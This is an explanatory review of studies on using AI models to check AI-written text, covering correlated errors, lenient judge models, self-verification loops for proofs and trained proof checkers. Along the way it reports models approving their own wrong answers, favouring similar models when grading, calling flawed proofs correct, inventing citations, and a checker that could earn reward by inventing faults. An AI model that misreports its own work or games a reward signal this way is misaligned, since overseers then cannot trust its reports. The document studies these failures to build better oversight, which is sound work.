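*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It uses two public collections of answers, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032. In the 71-model collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the 349-model collection, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 percent.

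Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other known features and found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by 2.2 points in the smaller collection and 6.6 in the larger. Models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A builder who replaces one leading model with another company's therefore gets less variety than they might expect.

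These figures describe how similar two models' errors are when both are wrong. They don't show how often an auditor would share the editor's error, and multiple-choice questions raise agreement by offering only a few wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did find that checking weaker models against another model's answers overstated their accuracy, because an error counted as correct whenever both models made it.

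Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity affects a model's verdicts on written answers. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure of similarity removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

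Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. $\kappa_p$ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree about 81.3 percent of the time. If they instead agree 90 percent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.46.

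Nine models then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those by the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. The judge could equally be accepting wrong answers because it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it is marking.

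Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the errors of more capable models were more alike. All of this evidence is correlational. Showing that similarity causes the lenient marking would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and they don't know of a way to do that.

Recent models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

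A correlation of 0.42 has a large effect. If two judges each err on a share $p$ of items and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that the second judge errs where the first has erred is

$$p + \rho\,(1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.42$, the second judge repeats about 48 percent of the first one's errors and catches the rest, whereas an independent judge would be expected to repeat 10 percent. Some of the measured overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because wherever the key is wrong, every accurate judge seems to make the same error. The 48 percent figure is only an illustration, because comparing two answers is a different task from editing and auditing a document.

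Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time, only 9.6 percent led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat that answer every time as well. This figure is lower than in the other studies partly because the questions had no fixed options, which allowed many different wrong answers, and because errors that Llama made only some of the time weren't counted. The result is still encouraging, since the errors that matter most to the shared-weights argument are those a model makes every time, and Llama didn't consistently repeat most of Qwen's. However, it comes from a single pair of older models, and the later work suggests that errors overlap more between today's strongest ones.

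### Same-model and different-model auditors compared

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models check answers to nine sets of problems. The answers came from the model itself, from others in its family or from other families. They measured the benefit of a check as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. By this measure, the benefit in the earlier example of 1,000 statements is 8.8 percentage points with the independent auditor and 3.5 with the correlated one.

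Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A model accepted more wrong answers from another model when their solutions were more alike.

This supports using a different auditor, with two reservations. First, strong reasoning models already check themselves while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model has fewer errors left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the answers by Qwen3 models, and in 1 to 2 percent of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Second, the comparison keeps the checker fixed and changes whose answers it checks, whereas a builder has a fixed editor and chooses among auditors.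 A strong model that checks other families' work will often be checking weaker models, which leave more errors to catch.

Song's experiment is closer to that choice, because all its reviewers checked the same 30 texts, which Claude had written. Reviews were scored from 0 to 100, combining the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. With identical prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1 and Claude in a fresh conversation scored 28.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. The type of text seemed to matter more. On tutorials, all six setups with a different model scored 30 to 42, while the four with Claude scored 17 to 25. On program code, Claude had the highest score, 40.7, and GPT-5.4's best was 37.2. Song gives no margins of error for the scores by type of text.

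The clearest advantage of using a different model was that the two reviews covered a wider range of errors. On average, 52 percent of the errors found by two separate Claude reviews appeared in both, compared with 37 to 46 percent when one review came from another company's model. Mixed pairs found more errors than pairs of Claude reviews whichever runs Song combined, at 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors compared with 30.0 to 42.7 percent. The scoring program may have put Claude at a disadvantage because it compared findings with a Korean answer key, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English.

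According to Song's records, Claude planted the errors itself and noted the correct version of each, so they are unlikely to reflect any false beliefs Claude holds. An auditor with different weights should have its greatest advantage on errors that come from such beliefs, so the experiment may understate how much such an auditor would add.

### What a second model costs

Nobody in these experiments worked out the price of each additional error found. Song matched the number of reviews but recorded the amount of text processed only for Google's models. Kohli's results at least suggest where to stop. The information in a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ is roughly equal to that of

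$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For the nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. The first five judges supplied 90 percent of this, so the other four added almost nothing. On none of the three main datasets did the majority vote clearly beat the best single judge, and on two it did worse, by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Money for more auditors may be better spent on one good one.

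A different model also raises false alarms because it lacks knowledge that the editor has. Song sorted 1,995 findings by other companies' models that matched no planted error, and attributed 187 to such gaps in the models' knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool mentioned in the text didn't exist, typically one connected with Claude. An editor that acted on such a finding would delete a correct statement. The sorting relied on keywords and nobody checked it by hand, so the numbers are approximate.

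The most serious drawback of moving the audit to a cheaper model for independence is that the new auditor may miss more errors than the editor's own model would. In Song's test, the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20 to 24 percent of the planted errors in an average review, while Claude found 27 percent in a fresh conversation.

Hossain and colleagues found the same conflict between independence and ability. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. On the 400 answer pairs, this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs that tested judgements about safety, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did better than those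 three, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent. Adding the small models improved the vote of the six leading models by 1.5 points on the first set and 4.0 on the second.

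## When a model can check what it could not write correctly

Shared errors would matter less if checking a text were easier than writing it. A model could then catch some of the errors it tends to make as editor when it works as auditor, and the builder wouldn't need a second, possibly weaker model.

Finding a number that satisfies $x^3 + x = 130$ takes some trial and error, but checking an answer only takes substitution. Substituting 6 gives 216 + 6 = 222, so 6 is wrong, while substituting 5 gives 125 + 5 = 130, so 5 is correct. The same model can answer 6 and then recognize the mistake, because substitution is a different and simpler calculation than finding the answer.

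Now suppose a summary of a drug leaflet leaves out a warning about a rare allergic reaction. The auditor has nothing to substitute, so it has to read the leaflet, decide which warnings patients need and look for each one in the summary. The editor made its mistake when deciding which warnings matter, and the same model may well treat this one as unimportant again while auditing.

### The generation-verification gap

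Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's own checking improves its answers. Let $f$ be the model that answers, $g$ the model that checks, and $J(f)$ the average quality of $f$'s answers. The checker gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight. Under a pass/fail rule the weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is what remains of $f$'s answers once the checker has thrown out the ones it rejects. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain:

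$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When one model does both jobs, $f$ and $g$ are the same. With pass/fail verdicts, the gap is essentially the benefit that Lu and colleagues measured, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. A checker that rejects half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones has a gap of zero.

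Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and checked each answer once. The models did not revise their answers, so the experiment measured filtering, not the full refinement loop.

In mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while the smallest models mostly had none. The gains were modest. In one comparison, the gap for Qwen2-72B was 2.1 to 2.5 points with any single checking method and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model checking an answer lacks the same facts it lacked when writing it.

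On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking, even though a completed grid is easy to check because each number may appear only once in a row, column or box. For Qwen2-72B, average accuracy rose from 8.8 percent for all solutions to 25.8 percent for accepted ones, so most of what it accepted was still wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. With the same checker, the gain from checking shrank as the answering model got stronger, because its errors were harder to find.

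The trivia result doesn't hold for all facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, but it accepted 80 percent of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones.

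The two studies differ mainly in where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied them, whereas Song and colleagues used the model's own. A model probably rates its own wrong answers as plausible, which makes them harder to reject. An auditor in a same-model loop has to catch errors of this kind.

Davidson and colleagues also found that models they trained on a changed version of a fact began to give the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. In the earlier example of a maximum dose lowered from four tablets to three, an auditor with this weakness could pass a draft with either number.

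### One model solving and checking Olympiad problems

Proofs are harder to check than equations or sudoku grids. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. Someone has to read the proof and judge every step. If a model can do that with its own proofs, the case for same-model auditing is much stronger.

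The best-known attempt is by Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a competition for school pupils with six problems a year, each requiring a full proof. Huang and Yang used one model for every step, with no web search or other tools:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
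3. Under a verifier prompt, it checks the solution line by line and lists the faults.
4. Optionally, it reviews the list and deletes faults that aren't real.
5. It revises the solution using the list, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts or rejects the solution.

Under the verifier prompt, the model must find faults but not fix them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification, where the conclusion may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. When the model finds a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and keeps checking, so that one report can cover the whole proof. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes five out of five checks, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up.

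With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, the loop solved five of the six problems from 2025, which is 83.3 percent, though the paper gives 85.7. In an outside test, each model had written 32 solutions per problem and picked its best one for human graders, who gave scores ranging from 21.4 percent for Grok-4 to 38.1 percent for GPT-5.

The weak point is that Huang and Yang name no outside judge of the loop's proofs, though they print them in full. In a comment quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, someone who appears to be one of the two reports having checked the solutions carefully. Huang and Yang also give no figures for the auditor's accuracy, only their impression from informal use that it seldom misses a critical error and would very likely catch a missed one if run again. If they are right, its misses happen by chance. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much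 from the IMO* (2025), the problem set was also unusual because it contained only one hard problem instead of the usual two.

Running the loop many times makes the five-pass rule less reliable. In the documentation for their code, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (2025), Yang and Huang recommend running 10 to 20 copies of the loop in parallel on harder problems. If a flawed proof has a 50 percent chance of passing each independent check, it has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. If 20 copies each produce such a proof, the chance that at least one passes all five checks is 47 percent.

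An outside test on a different competition is better evidence. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent competitions, ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5 percent and would have placed third among 434 human participants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7 percent and would have placed 92nd.

This is a large gain for a full same-model loop, and it was measured by outsiders. It doesn't show how much of it came from the auditor, because the loop also gave the model far more room to reason. Huang and Yang also noticed clear improvements at step 2, before any audit. Still, the result limits how far we can generalize the 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models made their answers worse by reviewing them. The newer loop used much stronger models and rejected solutions that kept failing,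 while the older method always returned an answer.

### Training a model to audit

Huang and Yang changed only the prompts, but Shao, Luo and colleagues changed the model's weights in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) because they had found that prompts weren't enough. When they asked their model to write a proof and evaluate it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a trained checker easily found flaws.

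To train that checker, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with fatal errors. The model then scored the proofs itself. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the expert score and $s'$ was the model's score, and training adjusted the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely.

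If a proof deserves 0, a model can earn the full reward by giving it 0 for a fault that doesn't exist. An auditor that did this would correctly reject bad drafts but send the editor to repair the wrong sentence. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the checker's findings as well, and trained a second checker to judge whether each reported fault was real and justified the score. Multiplying the reward by this judgement raised the average quality of the findings from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The second checker supplied both the reward and the quality figures, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

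The last step was to teach the model that writes proofs to audit them. It wrote a proof and then an evaluation with a score. For replies in the required format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the trained checker's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of its evaluation. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the model admits this and explains why, and 0 if the model claims the proof is perfect, so the model gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it.

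Training an auditor on expert scores puts some of the experts' judgement into its weights, whereas a prompt that says "act as a meticulous examiner" adds no knowledge of what flawed proofs look like. Later rounds of training needed less expert judgement, and in the last two the checkers labelled all the new proofs themselves. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert opinion.

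In a large search, the finished model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and audited each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 audits per problem in the first round. It then revised the best proofs using the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 audits. Mathematicians judged the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
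|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems had passed all 64 audits, and for the others the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. Because experts checked the proofs afterwards, this is the best evidence here that passing an audit by the same model can indicate that a proof is correct. However, twenty problems are too few to establish how often a wrong proof would pass, and few builders could afford thousands of audits per document.

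### Results from 2026

Researchers have since applied same-model checking to research problems, usually with people making the final decision. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it independently solved four open problems out of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study and counts 13 problems that the system addressed, five with solutions that seemed to be new and eight with solutions already in the literature. The AI's checking narrowed down the candidates, and human experts then evaluated those that remained.

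*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of problems in theoretical computer science, never counts a system's own verdict towards its score. GPT-5.5 produced proofs through a discussion between a prover role and a verifier role. One of the paper's authors reviewed ten of these proofs that an external check had accepted, and all ten were correct. That is encouraging, but a process that produced a wrong proof a quarter of the time would still produce ten correct ones in a row about one time in 18.

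The results were much worse when models checked their answers to questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions such as where a finding was in an image, then judged its own answer in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

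They were also more lenient with their own errors than with those of the other five models. After adjusting for how lenient each auditor was and how hard each model's errors were to spot, an auditor's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At the lower figure, an auditor that accepts 60 percent of other models' wrong answers would accept 78 percent of its own. The prompt didn't say who had written the answer, so a likely explanation is that the model misread the image the same way when it answered and when it audited.

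Repeating the loop for five rounds corrected at most 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers. Between 67 and 96 percent, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the auditor's approval. Jin and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing their first answer, and 79.0 percent of the wrong answers came back the same or compatible with the original error.

A narrower question worked better. If the new answer differed from the old one, the model reduced the disagreement to a single visible detail, such as which side of the image a shadow was on. In a fresh call, the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and this observation decided the verdict. This overturned 23.9 percent of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1 percent of the correct ones. The method can't be used when the model repeats its original answer.

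Even a check that runs code can repeat an error if the model that wrote the code also designs the check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering software. In 71 of them, the program and the reference calculation that the model used to test it shared an error or an untested assumption. Kimi K3, for instance, misinterpreted a material property when it wrote the program and made the same mistake when it calculated the expected test results. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often such tests succeed.

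### From proofs to edited prose

The loops that succeeded used capable models, and in DeepSeek's case a model trained on expert judgements. Their auditors checked many times against an agreed standard, that every step must follow from what came before. An Olympiad loop can also report failure if it finds no sound proof, whereas a hospital that needs a leaflet will be tempted to release the last draft.

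Narrow questions helped too. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single general-purpose judge agreed poorly with human markers, while five judges that each looked for one kind of fault agreed well. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent that checks proofs step by step rejected all 10 invalid proofs in a small test and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

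None of these studies involved editing prose, so we can only infer how they apply to it. Comparing individual statements with the source should carry over best. An auditor can check "10 mg every morning" against the original much as it checks a line of algebra, even if it couldn't write the sentence well.

Omissions are harder to detect in prose than in proofs. If a proof lacks a necessary step, the conclusion no longer follows, but a summary that omits an allergy warning still reads as complete.

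A builder can make omissions easier to check by splitting the audit in two. The auditor first lists every warning in the source without seeing the draft, then looks for each one in the draft, which is a narrow task with a clear answer. The model may still leave the same rare warning off the list. But listing every warning doesn't require it to judge importance, so it may well list one that it would drop from a summary. The builder can test this by comparing the model's lists with a pharmacist's on a few documents.

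This procedure can miss changes of emphasis. Suppose the source opens with "Stop taking the tablets and call a doctor if you develop a rash", and the draft moves that sentence to the end, after the storage instructions. Every item on the list is still present, so every lookup succeeds. The auditor could check that the warning comes first only if someone has already decided that it should.

For tone, a model may be able to recognise better writing than it can produce. Davidson and colleagues call this an aesthetic gap and cite experiments in which models preferred stronger models' outputs to their own. But there is no correct answer to check tone against, so the auditor's preference could equally be a taste that patients don't share. A builder would have to ask patients which version they found clearer and more reassuring.

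## What separating the two roles changes

A common response to concerns about same-model auditing is to keep the two roles strictly separate. Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, states the rule as "The executor cannot be the auditor". Calboreanu most often had Claude write a document and ChatGPT audit it, and reports that separate auditing caught false citations, structural gaps and departures from the specification that self-review had missed. The evidence is one practitioner's record of 200 interactions over four months, without a controlled comparison. Even if the rule works, we can't tell why from such a record, because switching tools changes the model, the conversation and the instructions at once.

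A builder who keeps the same model can still separate the roles in five ways, and can change each one independently.

| What differs between the roles | Misses this could prevent | Misses it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Errors the model would notice if asked to look | Facts the model lacks, misreadings it repeats |
| Conversation history | Errors it overlooks in its own turn, scores that drift upwards, faults the editor has argued away | The same facts and misreadings |
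| Evidence shown | Omissions and contradictions that only the source reveals | Misreadings of the source, errors in the source |
| Permission to edit | New errors in changes that nobody audits | Anything the auditor doesn't notice |
| Output format | Findings too vague to act on, verdicts without reasons | Anything the auditor doesn't notice |

Of the five, only the evidence shown can give the auditor a fact that the model lacks.

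### Telling the model to audit

A model told to update a text may treat everything already in it as correct. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) gave models both editing and auditing tasks in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, using cancer guidelines from Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the blood and cancer specialists' societies in German-speaking countries.

For the updating task, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high searched the web in August 2025 and proposed changes to Onkopedia's 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Two months later, Onkopedia published its own revision with 30 substantive changes. Gemini's proposals matched 36.7 percent of these changes and o4-mini-high's matched 40 percent, counting partial matches as half. Gemini's proposals also contained 36 errors and o4-mini-high's contained 62, and o4-mini-high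 invented 12 studies.

In December, the same two models, prompted to act as medical editors, looked for errors in 28 recently updated guidelines. Gemini listed suspected errors and o4-mini-high checked the list. They found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline and several content errors. One was a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to sort leukaemia patients by risk. The mistake could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk and changed the first treatment.

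Knauer and colleagues remark that the models found errors only when explicitly told to look for them, and otherwise tended to copy them. Their one example is an invalid trial registration number, which a model copied from a published paper into its update. This was not a controlled comparison, because the two tasks used different texts and nobody asked a model to audit the paper with the invalid number. A valid number has eight digits and this one has seven, so a short program could have caught the error.

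The study is also limited as evidence about same-model loops because models from two companies did the audit together, and people had written the guidelines they audited. Knauer and colleagues checked every error the models flagged but didn't search for errors the models had missed.

Still, an instruction to audit plausibly helps, since it directs the model's attention to errors. A narrower instruction, like a checklist, can focus that attention further. Song's paper *Cross-Context Review* includes an example from its own preparation. One fresh session reviewed the draft and reported 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. A later session focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author details in 7 of the 15 entries, which the earlier session had not flagged.

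Brilliant proposes taking this further by giving one model several auditor roles, such as a mathematician looking for gaps in a proof and a referee looking for reasons to reject. Each role might miss different errors, but Brilliant hasn't tested this.

### Deleting the editor's conversation

In theory, a fresh conversation helps because the auditor misses some of the editor's errors as a result of sharing its context. Suppose the editor has reasoned its way to a wrong dose. An auditor in the same conversation reads that reasoning first and may accept it, while an auditor in a fresh conversation sees only the dose.

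In terms of the earlier formula, the share $s$ of errors that an auditor never catches has two parts:

$$s = s_{\text{weights}} + s_{\text{conversation}}$$

The auditor misses the errors in $s_{\text{weights}}$ in any conversation, but misses those in $s_{\text{conversation}}$ only when it has seen the editor's work. Deleting the conversation therefore removes at most the errors in $s_{\text{conversation}}$. Brilliant also acknowledges that a fresh conversation can't remove errors rooted in the model's weights or training. How much deleting the conversation helps depends on the size of $s_{\text{conversation}}$, which can't be derived from theory.

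Brilliant offers only informal observations on that point. Critics often changed a harsh assessment to a positive one after hearing an author's defence of a manuscript, and critics in separate fresh conversations often disagreed with one another. Brilliant presents these observations as the origin of the theory, not a test of it. The theory makes the testable prediction that auditors in fresh conversations will catch errors that auditors in the original conversation miss.

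*Cross-Context Review* reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. It used the same 30 Korean texts that Song later gave to other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written them, did all the reviewing, under four conditions:

- It reviewed the text in the conversation that had produced it.
- It reviewed the text a second time in that conversation, with its first review visible.
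- It reviewed the text in a fresh conversation that also contained the original request.
- It reviewed the text in a fresh conversation that contained nothing else but the review instructions.

The second condition controls for the benefit of looking twice, and the third for the effect of knowing what the user wanted. Song ran each condition three times on every text, 360 reviews in total. The combined score in the last column runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for reviews that find the planted errors and report little else.

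| What the auditor had | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| The original conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| The text and the request, in a fresh conversation | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| The text only, in a fresh conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |

Review in a fresh conversation with the text alone had the highest combined score, but its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the original conversation isn't statistically significant (p = 0.26), and it found slightly fewer of the errors. The two conditions were within 6 points of each other for each type of error. Both found few of the omissions, 19 percent in the fresh conversation and 20 percent in the original one. Review in the fresh conversation found more of the most serious errors (40 percent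 against 32) and fewer of the minor ones (18 percent against 22), but Song didn't test these differences for significance.

The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh conversation, based on the first of three runs. The fresh conversation scored 37.2 in that run, but 25.0 and 23.7 in the next two. Song also found that in one run of the single review in the original conversation, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so they may not be the model's unedited output. Including that run would make the advantage significant (p = 0.043). Song excluded it, which removed the advantage, and withdrew the claim.

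In the one result that held up, a review in a fresh conversation scored higher than a second review in the original conversation (p = 0.004). The second review found fewer of the planted errors and reported more findings that matched none of them, averaging 4.4 per text compared with 3.1 in the fresh conversation. A builder who wants another audit should therefore probably start a new conversation for it. Even this comparison is confounded by language, because Claude reviewed in Korean in the original conversation and in English in the fresh one. Claude may review better in English, but scoring English reviews against a Korean answer key may lower their scores.

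Song's later comparison of which errors the reviews found is a more direct test of the theory. If reviewing in the original conversation made the model miss a particular group of errors, a fresh review should find a noticeably different set. When one review came from the original conversation and the other from a fresh one, on average 59.9 percent of the errors found by either review were found by both. This overlap was 61.8 percent for two reviews from the original conversation and 52.2 percent for two from fresh conversations. Changing the conversation therefore made no more difference than running the same review again, whereas changing the model lowered the overlap.

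In this experiment, $s_{\text{conversation}}$ looks small. But the planted errors made it unlikely that the experiment would support the theory. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted them in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced each text contained no reasoning in favour of its errors. A real editor's conversation might contain a paragraph defending an error, such as the claim that half of a 10 mg tablet is 2.5 mg. To test the theory properly, someone would have to collect errors that an editor had made and defended, then have the same model audit them with and without the defence.

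Other experiments give better reasons to delete the conversation. When Pan and colleagues removed the history, GPT-3.5's inflated essay scores moved back towards the human scores. Chen and colleagues found that models rejected more false claims when a copy of the claim appeared outside their own reasoning. A fresh review also takes less computation. Song estimates that it processes about 5,000 tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text, while a conversation that produces a document typically runs to more than 50,000. Reviewing in a fresh conversation is a sensible default, although nobody has shown that it reliably finds more errors than one review in the original conversation.

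### Reporting without editing

An auditor that may edit can correct a wrong dose without reporting it. If the correction is also wrong, the new error goes out unaudited. An auditor that can only report has to send the problem back to the editor, and then audits the editor's next draft. This protects the text from unaudited changes but doesn't help the auditor notice errors it would otherwise miss.

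Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, split the work this way to produce mathematical models that predict how materials such as rubber, skin or brain tissue respond to stretching or squeezing. A Creator writes the model as program code, and an Inspector audits the code against nine physical constraints, one of which is that the material's stored energy can't be negative. The Inspector sends back any proposal in which it finds a violation, and only proposals that pass leave the loop.

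Separate test programs then checked the finished models at many sampled deformations. With the Inspector, the share of models that passed all the tests rose from 90 to 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47 to 60 percent for Kimi K2.5. Tacke and colleagues give results for each language model separately, which implies that the same one played both roles, although they describe the roles only as two agents.

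The gain is evidence that an audit of this kind can help. But although every finished model had passed the Inspector, 5 percent of those from Opus and 40 percent of those from Kimi still violated at least one constraint. Kimi made more errors as Creator and also let more of them through as Inspector. This is consistent with the idea that the two roles may share weaknesses, but Kimi's Inspector also had many more faulty models to catch.

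The comparison between a Creator alone and a Creator with an Inspector measures the benefit of adding an audit and more attempts. It doesn't isolate the benefit of forbidding the auditor to edit. That would require comparing the Inspector with a second agent that could rewrite the code itself.

The standard Inspector can't run the test programs, so it judges the code by reading it. Tacke and colleagues also built a variant in which the Inspector can run them. This changes the auditor's evidence as well as its role, because a program can expose a violation that the language model would overlook in the code. It also makes the final score less independent, because the same programs also grade the result. If they don't sample the deformation at which the model being tested breaks down, both the audit and the grading will miss the failure.

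### Withholding the source

After the reviews described above, the first version of *Cross-Context Review* still attributed two figures (45.2 and 79.2 percent) to Tsui that don't appear in Tsui's paper. An auditor that sees only the draft can't reliably detect this kind of error, even in a new conversation.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much worse an auditor performs when it can't see the material a text must be consistent with. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information for an estimate. An auditor that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the same auditor also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

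The main test used claims from 11 collections, and people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a source document. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims the auditor flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. Three auditors of very different prices scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The best auditor without the source scored far below the worst auditor with it, so paying for a stronger model didn't make up for the missing document.

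These auditors were not checking their own text, so the result isn't about self-correction. But it shows how easily someone building a same-model loop can create a blind spot by separating the roles too thoroughly. Pasting only the draft into a fresh conversation removes the source along with the editor's reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues state precisely what the auditor needs. Let $w$ be a possible source, $y$ a draft, and $a(y,w)$ the correct verdict on that draft given that source. Let $h(w)$ be the part of the source that the auditor sees. The auditor sees enough if, for any two possible sources $w$ and $w'$,

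$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \text{ for every draft } y$$

The builder may hide a difference between two sources only if that difference never changes the verdict. In the earlier tablet example, one possible source halves the dose for patients over 75 and for those with kidney disease, and another halves it only for patients over 75. The draft that mentions only age is wrong under the first source and right under the second. An auditor that sees neither source has the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

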